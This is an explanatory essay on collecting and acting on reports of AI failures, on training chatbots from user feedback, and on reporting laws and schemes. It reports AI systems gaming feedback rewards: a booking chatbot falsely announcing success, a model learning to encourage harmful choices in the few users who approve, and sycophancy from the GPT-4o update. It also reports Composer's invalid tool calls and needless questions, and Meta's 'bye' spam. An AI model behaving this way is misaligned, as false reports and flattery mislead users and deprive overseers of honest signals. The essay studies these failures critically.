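Reports of rare failures are the first to be dismissed, because a report's credibility depends on how common the failure is. The passenger's hazard report had a 3% chance of being right when the car missed a hazard in one situation in 10,000. If the car missed a hazard in one situation in 100, the same report would have a 75% chance of being right. Ranking reports by the number that match also pushes rare failures down the list, since few people encounter them.

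A better rule is to read a report when the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the cost of reading it. If deadly medical advice would do £1 million of harm, a 3% chance that a report of it is right justifies spending up to £30,000 on an investigation. By the same rule, the ten-thousandth complaint about the button may not be worth three minutes of reading.

The team may still receive more reports worth reading than it can read. The operator then needs more staff, better tools or a smaller service, because raising the threshold would only hide the shortage.

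### Sorting with language models

A language model can do much of the first reading, but the operator needs to know which reports it gets wrong. Suppose a model keeps 95% of the reports about real faults and discards 90% of the others. Of the 100,000 weekly reports, it would pass on 1,900 about real faults and 9,800 others. Reading these would take about 15 people instead of 125, and about one report in six would concern a real fault, instead of one in 50.

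The model would also discard 100 reports of real faults every week. This would hardly matter if they all concerned the button that had moved, but if they concerned faults unlike any in the model's training data, the operator would lose the reports it most needs from people. Stenberg's (2026) talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* lists AI security analysers "dismissing valid reports" among the problems AI has brought to open-source projects.

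An operator that uses a model to sort reports should have people check a random sample of those it discards, without telling them the reports were discarded. Testing the model on old reports is not enough, because the operator knows the truth only about those that someone investigated. The operator can also rewrite a genuine report in clumsy English or another language and see whether the score changes. A report's credibility score shouldn't depend on how well it is written, particularly now that AI can make an imaginary fault sound convincing.

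## When feedback buttons train the system

An operator with more complaints than it can read could use them for training without reading them. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The operator can treat a thumbs-down as a report and look for the fault behind it, or as a *reward signal*, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely and others less likely.

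Training a system on user feedback can ruin that feedback as a way to detect failures. Suppose a chatbot books travel and 10% of its bookings fail. When it admits a failure, 30% of users press thumbs-down, compared with 1% after a successful booking. Now suppose training on these ratings leads the chatbot to announce success every time. Few users discover that their booking failed before they close the chat, so only 2% of those with a failed booking press thumbs-down.

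| Per 10,000 bookings | Failed bookings | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 390 |
| After training, with failures hidden | 1,000 | 110 |
| If engineers had repaired the booking tool instead | 0 | 100 |

Complaints fall by 72%, almost as much as if someone had fixed the fault, but just as many travellers have no ticket. The likelihood ratio of a thumbs-down also drops from 30 to 2, so the operator can learn much less from the remaining complaints. These users all rated honestly, unlike the malicious raters in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments.

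A chatbot can also avoid complaints through *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

### Why companies train on feedback anyway

User ratings cost almost nothing, arrive every day and come from real use of the product. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare answers according to written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users.

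Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. Their system collects responses, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, the code that Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

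These gains are small, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may accumulate many. If the company refused to train on feedback, its system would also repeat mistakes that users have already pointed out.

### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, training changes the chance of each answer as follows:

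new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model corrects it 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so agreeing earns one point more than correcting. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 2 and 83% with β = 3. Stronger training makes agreement the model's usual behaviour, even though the raters' preference hasn't changed.

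The effect is much smaller when the model rarely agrees to begin with. If it agreed once in 1,000 times, training with β = 3 would raise the rate to about 2%. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the model could easily agree or disagree, such as whether a user was right to quit a job.

Weak training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average than answers that correct the user. Strong training can increase sycophancy even when corrections receive higher rewards on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

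### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

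OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores correcting the user one point above agreeing, while users' ratings score agreeing two points above correcting. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, correcting scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher.

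OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

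The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one measure, and the update had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would therefore have done well on that measure. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

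Ratings from ChatGPT's users therefore helped cause the fault that other feedback from users, their written complaints, helped expose. The raters and the complainers may have been different people, but they were also judging different things. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer, often about their own idea, and the praise can seem deserved. People who write complaints may have noticed that ChatGPT praises every idea, or seen other people's screenshots. They also explain what is wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

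It isn't certain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. In a blog post, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, and thought its biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

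### Approval of harmful answers

People often give high ratings to answers that do them no good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

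Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who got them were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Training on the ratings would produce more sycophancy in either case.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that the person was the victim of a conspiracy. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when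 users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted what they had done.

So people seem to penalise harm only once they recognise it. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more sceptical answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how often answers were harmful, which suggests other training signals can offset part of the bias in raw ratings.

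### Learning whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users approved of being encouraged, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

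This harm would be very hard to find from complaints, because the few users it affects like the model's answers and nobody else sees anything wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, with scores no different from those before training.

In another task, which closely resembled the booking example, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model said so. The model learned to claim success, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book yet. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking. Adding standard safety data to the training data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which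 could make a developer overconfident.

The users were simulated and the models were small by today's standards, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. The experiments don't show how often a commercial chatbot would behave like this, but companies have since published results from real users that show milder versions of the same problem.

### Hearts and goodbyes

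Han and colleagues at Meta trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn heart reactions. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
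|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes at every turn. Per million answers, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received about 280 more hearts and said "bye" about 21,000 more times. The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

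Han and colleagues considered the middle version a healthy balance. That may be right for a chatbot people use mainly for company, but a heart reaction measures warmth better than it measures accuracy.

Cursor's engineers originally threw away training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer started making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The engineers saw the editing rate fall and changed the reward.

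Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each trick a model tries on them works like a bug report. The argument is plausible for programming, where bad code often fails soon after someone runs it. It is less convincing for advice about a marriage, which may take years to prove wrong. Even at Cursor, it was monitoring of the editing rate that revealed the unnecessary questions. A programmer who gets a polite question may not realise that anything is wrong.

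### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message can be more informative than a rating because it may explain what was wrong. But in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, *WildReward* (2026) found no explicit feedback in about 82% of follow-up messages and negative feedback in 17%. Some of the negative feedback was unjustified, such as complaints about a correct refusal.

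Praise can be misleading too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that people sometimes praised a model for agreeing to a harmful request. The researchers also tested whether complaints help in training. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. For Vicuna-7B, one of these smaller models, using the WildChat complaints raised the score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered it on longer, harder ones from 28.0 to 23.4. Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative also gave mixed results.

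Newer work has partly overtaken this finding. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used follow-up messages and users' earlier conversations to improve both personalisation and instruction-following. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, then found a simpler way to learn from follow-ups. They calculate how likely the model is to write each word of its original answer, first without the user's next message and then with it:

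score for a word = log(chance with the message ÷ chance without it)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and then complains about a longer answer, the extra words get negative scores. When the user's next message is about something else, the scores are close to zero, so the model hardly changes.

Training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all five of the main benchmarks. Its score on difficult prompts, mostly maths and coding, rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead lowered that score from 14.0 to 13.4, although it still slightly improved instruction-following. Noisy feedback can therefore be useful, especially after filtering.

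None of the five benchmarks measures sycophancy, however. If a user wrongly insists that an answer is mistaken, the model may become more likely to agree after reading the objection, and this method would then train it to agree from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make the model behave badly.

### Keeping complaints informative

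The simplest protection is a "report a problem" button whose reports are never used as rewards in training. Engineers can still use the reports to find and repair a fault, then test the repair in some other way. Leaving some thumbs ratings out of training would not give the same protection, because a model that has learned to please most raters will also please those whose ratings were left out.

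Even a separate button has two weaknesses. An operator that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest reports is still selecting for few reports, whether or not that version fails less. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several answers can increase sycophancy much as training does, and picking among versions could do the same. A separate button also can't collect complaints that nobody thinks to make. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has taught a chatbot to hide failed bookings, users won't report those failures through any channel.

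Asking users the reason for a rating helps when they dislike the news in an answer rather than the answer itself. A traveller who presses thumbs-down and chooses "the booking failed" is reporting a fault in the booking tool, and training shouldn't penalize the chatbot for reporting the failure. But choosing a reason takes more effort than a single click, and users can only give reasons they know about.

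Where records exist, the operator should compare them with what the chatbot told the user. In the booking example, a check of 200 random bookings without a thumbs-down would find about 20 failures after training. The operator could then penalise every false confirmation, including those with a thumbs-up. Questions of opinion or personal advice usually have no such record. For cases where the model agrees with a false belief, Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This would not remove any sycophancy the model already had, and somebody would still have to decide which beliefs are false.

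Some harm becomes visible only later, so the operator can also ask again after a week or a month. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help detect regret, but users who have come to believe something false may remain satisfied for years. Counting how many users return is worse, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Questions about what happened are better, such as whether the ticket worked at the airport or whether the user and their sister are speaking again.

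## Who must receive reports and act on them

A separate complaint button protects people only if somebody reads the complaints. Most of the channels described so far belong to the company whose system failed, and that company can usually choose whether to answer a report. Public authorities have collected reports about other products for decades, and two American schemes handle them very differently.

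### Bank complaints and vaccine reports

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting agencies. It forwards most of them to the companies concerned, which should answer within 15 days, or within 60 if they first explain the delay. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent nearly 6 million of them to companies, which answered 99.6% on time. Companies closed 37% by making a correction, such as fixing a credit report, 53% by giving only an explanation, and fewer than 1% by paying money.

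VAERS, the vaccine-reporting system, also accepts reports from anyone, and the law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain events. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, government scientists search the reports for a *signal*, meaning a pattern or an unusually high number of reports about one vaccine. They then investigate whether the vaccine caused the reported events.

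Dai and colleagues, who proposed aggregated individual reporting, use the two schemes to argue that collecting reports isn't enough. The CFPB treats a complaint as a dispute to settle, while VAERS treats a report as one observation among many. Suppose a bank wrongly charges 100,000 customers a $20 fee, and 500 of them complain. If the bank refunds all 500 within 15 days, it has settled every complaint, but the other 99,500 customers have still lost about $2 million. Someone who counted the complaints might have noticed the pattern, but the bank can settle each one without anyone counting them.

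VAERS can reveal a pattern with far fewer reports. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 reports of infants who developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. It recommended postponing further doses, according to CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece from an infectious-disease research centre. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. But no family could learn from the 15 reports whether the vaccine had harmed their own child.

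### How well the contrast holds up

Dai and colleagues also write that the CFPB does not directly analyse complaints. This is too strong. The CFPB's annual report describes staff analysing the text of complaints and of companies' replies, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Enforcement Investigations Process* (2024) lists complaints among the sources that enforcement staff use to identify possible violations. Dai and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, the database as a whole has never led to enforcement or new laws. That may be closer to the truth, since neither document describes a case that began with a pattern in the complaints.

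A large number of complaints doesn't guarantee enforcement. Ankura's *Analyzing 10 Years of CFPB Enforcement Activity* found that credit reporting accounted for more than half of nearly 4 million complaints but only 2% of the bureau's litigation. This isn't necessarily neglect, since many of the complaints may have been about errors that a company could correct without a lawsuit.

A single complaint can both help resolve one person's problem and inform regulation. Littwin (2016) describes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint process as a possible low-cost alternative to suing and a source of data for rules and enforcement, though the people who complain are not a random sample. Dai and colleagues agree that the focus on individual cases is a design choice, because academics have found worrying trends in the same complaints.

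The CDC says that most events reported to VAERS turn out to be unrelated to vaccination, so scientists often test a signal in a separate system, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New White Paper Analyzes U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System and Suggests Improvements* calls this active surveillance, because it doesn't wait for people to report. The equivalent for a chatbot would be its operator's logs. A government that copied only the VAERS form couldn't check the signals it found.

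### Changes in 2026

The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and roughly 19 times as many in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 88% concerned credit reporting. In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the increase partly on credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers. It said it could not rely on the complaints as a picture of the market until it had fixed these problems.

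The evidence of misuse is hard to judge. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but a single credit-reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of those returns. It may attract more fraud than its rivals or apply the fraud label more freely. Any scheme that lets a company dismiss complaints about itself should have someone else check a sample of the dismissals.

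In August the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of what happened, saying they were unverified, one-sided and damaging to companies' reputations. The bureau still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies. But journalists, researchers and consumer advocates had also used the database, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026), and they will find it much harder to detect patterns in new complaints.

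Publishing complaints also put pressure on companies. *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2024) found that banks with complaints in the system lost share value and some of their deposit and mortgage business. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) argues that companies fix problems because complaints are public.

In October 2026 the US health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS and said people would be able to file reports from their mobile phones. The CIDRAP piece supports easier reporting but warns that payment will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are injured. If so, analysts will have to avoid comparing reports from before and after the change, as they would with a burst of publicity. It is also unclear how long VAERS will keep its present form. CIDRAP's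 *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* describes a new platform as its replacement, but the October plan still refers to VAERS.

### One report for several companies

Reports about AI go to a scattering of companies, security agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these reporting systems and found five problems:

1. *Channels are hard to find.* Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them. It was also often unclear whether a reporter could stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allowed.
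2. *The scope is confusing.* Google defines four kinds of attack through prompts, for example, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three.
3. *Forms ask for different things.* The number of required answers ranges from four to about 20, and many forms still leave out details that developers need.
4. *Recipients rarely share reports.* There is little evidence that developers warn competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
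5. *Some evidence is illegal to send.* This applies to sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. Only one of the 12 systems gave reporters guidance about it.

FLARE-AI is a free reporting form that covers any general-purpose AI system. People filing a report first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, they get directions to the proper authorities instead of the rest of the form. Everyone else must answer six questions and can fill in up to 30 fields, with irrelevant ones hidden.

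FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests sending it to developers, security agencies or incident databases. The reporter picks the recipients or downloads the file. This could save a lot of work. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out that one flaw may recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, and that reporting it to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

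FLARE-AI had not yet delivered much of that saving when it launched on 1 July. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the form, the file and the list of suggested recipients worked, but only a few organisations were receiving reports directly. They designed the system with 49 experts and tested it on security researchers, so it isn't yet clear whether an ordinary user would finish the form.

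By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports. This protects privacy and gives attackers no central list of unfixed flaws to steal, but nobody sees all the reports. Each recipient can look for patterns only in the reports it receives. If recipients later pool their reports, they will need to identify duplicates to avoid counting one complaint sent to ten organisations as ten.

The AI Incident Database does keep a public collection, including two of the Waymo cases described earlier. Anyone can submit an incident, but most entries describe events that were covered in the news. Dai and colleagues give the example of police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. That entry is useful to someone studying how police misuse AI, but it can't help an engineer estimate how often the software confuses two faces. FLARE-AI lists the database as a possible recipient, which might bring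 in more reports of faults that journalists haven't covered.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union have given the public formal ways to report, but only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) guarantees most reporters a decision.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 85 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any member of the public | Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | Anyone, about content they consider illegal |
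| Who must read the report | Nobody, although the state's Office of Emergency Services may | The national market surveillance authority | The service that hosts the content |
| By when | No deadline | No deadline in the article | Promptly, but with no fixed number of days |
| If nobody acts | No appeal in the reporting rules | No right to a particular outcome, though people can still go to court | Appeal to the platform, a dispute body or a regulator |

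California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism for reporting a "critical safety incident" (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13). This means a death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights or by losing control of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A wrong dose in a patient's notes is therefore not reportable under this law. Few users could ever see a model deceive its developer, so the mechanism probably suits outside researchers better.

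Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The office must review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review the public's. From 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so any public reports it doesn't review will be left out.

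Article 85 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets people complain to authorities about breaches of the Act. It covers many more systems than SB 53, and authorities must take complaints into account when they decide what to investigate. If they find a breach, they can make a company correct or withdraw its system. But many bad chatbot answers don't breach the Act. Some duties for high-risk systems also start later than Article 85, so people can't yet complain about breaches of them.

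The DSA has applied in full since February 2024 and has the most detailed rules. Under Article 16, a hosting service has to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content, confirm that it received a notice and tell the sender what it decided. If the notice makes the illegality obvious and the service does nothing, it can lose its protection from liability for the content. Under Article 20, someone who disagrees with a larger platform's decision has at least six months to appeal to the platform, and a person must be involved in the decision on the appeal. They can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding, or complain to the national regulator. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

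Articles 22 and 23 deal with the quality of reports. Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, such as Point de Contact, which regulators approve for their expertise and independence. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send obviously unfounded ones. This standard is sensible because it doesn't penalize occasional honest mistakes.

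However, the DSA covers illegal content rather than faulty AI. It can help someone get a defamatory deepfake removed from a social network, but it can't help someone whose chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice in a private conversation.

### Who should run the channel

Immediate warnings must go to the operator, because only the operator can stop the car. Deciding who should receive pooled evidence is harder, because the operator has the logs but may lose customers if it finds that its product is dangerous.

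Outsiders have less to hide but often can't tell whether their findings changed anything. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues recount that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube replied publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response. Statistics from Fairfare, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, did help bring about new legislation.

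Many outside projects also depend on grants and close when the grants end. UberCheats, a browser extension that once won praise, no longer exists.

A government agency has steadier funding and can compel answers, as the vehicle regulator did when it demanded Waymo's complaint counts. But the agency also depends on politicians. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint staff by 40% from its level at the start of 2025, although complaints had doubled in a year.

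The best arrangement would probably split the work between the operator and an independent body. The operator would receive every report and have a deadline to reply, as companies do for CFPB complaints. The independent body would automatically get a copy with the model version and other tags, but without the conversation unless the user agreed to share it. It would look for patterns, as VAERS does, and could demand the operator's logs when it found one. This would cost more than a single channel, and the body would have to keep exploitable security flaws secret until the operator had fixed them, but an operator could no longer hide a pattern by not looking for it.

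### Unpaid work and the right to a hearing

Reporting schemes can shift safety work onto the public. Someone who finds the right form and describes a fault does unpaid quality control for the company, often just after its product has failed them. A company that expects its users to find faults may also test less before release, which leaves the risk to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Paying people for reports would be fairer, but the curl project's experience suggests that rewards can attract junk reports.

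Dai and colleagues defend reporting on the grounds that people affected by a system deserve to have their concerns taken seriously. They compare AI systems to governments, which need the continuing consent of the people they govern, not just their votes at an election. By the same reasoning, asking the public to help write a model's rules before release isn't enough if people have no say once the model is in use.

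The comparison is fairly weak for a customer who can switch to another chatbot, but much stronger for bystanders. A cyclist in San Francisco never agreed to share the road with driverless cars and can't avoid them by cancelling an account.

A reporting system also has to do more than accept reports. Dai and colleagues borrow a scale on which reports have no effect at level 0, someone accepts them without having to act at level 1, and certain findings trigger a default response at level 2. For members of the public, SB 53 and Article 85 are at about level 1. An operator could reach level 2 by promising to restore the previous version of a model if the betting test flagged a group of users and the operator couldn't explain why within a week.

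People have no duty to report failures, even though they have a right to be heard. An operator should therefore test its system as thoroughly as if nobody would ever complain, and should not treat silence as approval. The operator also owes an answer to those who do report. The CFPB treats people better than VAERS does in this respect, even if it finds fewer patterns, because most people who complain get a written reply from the company.
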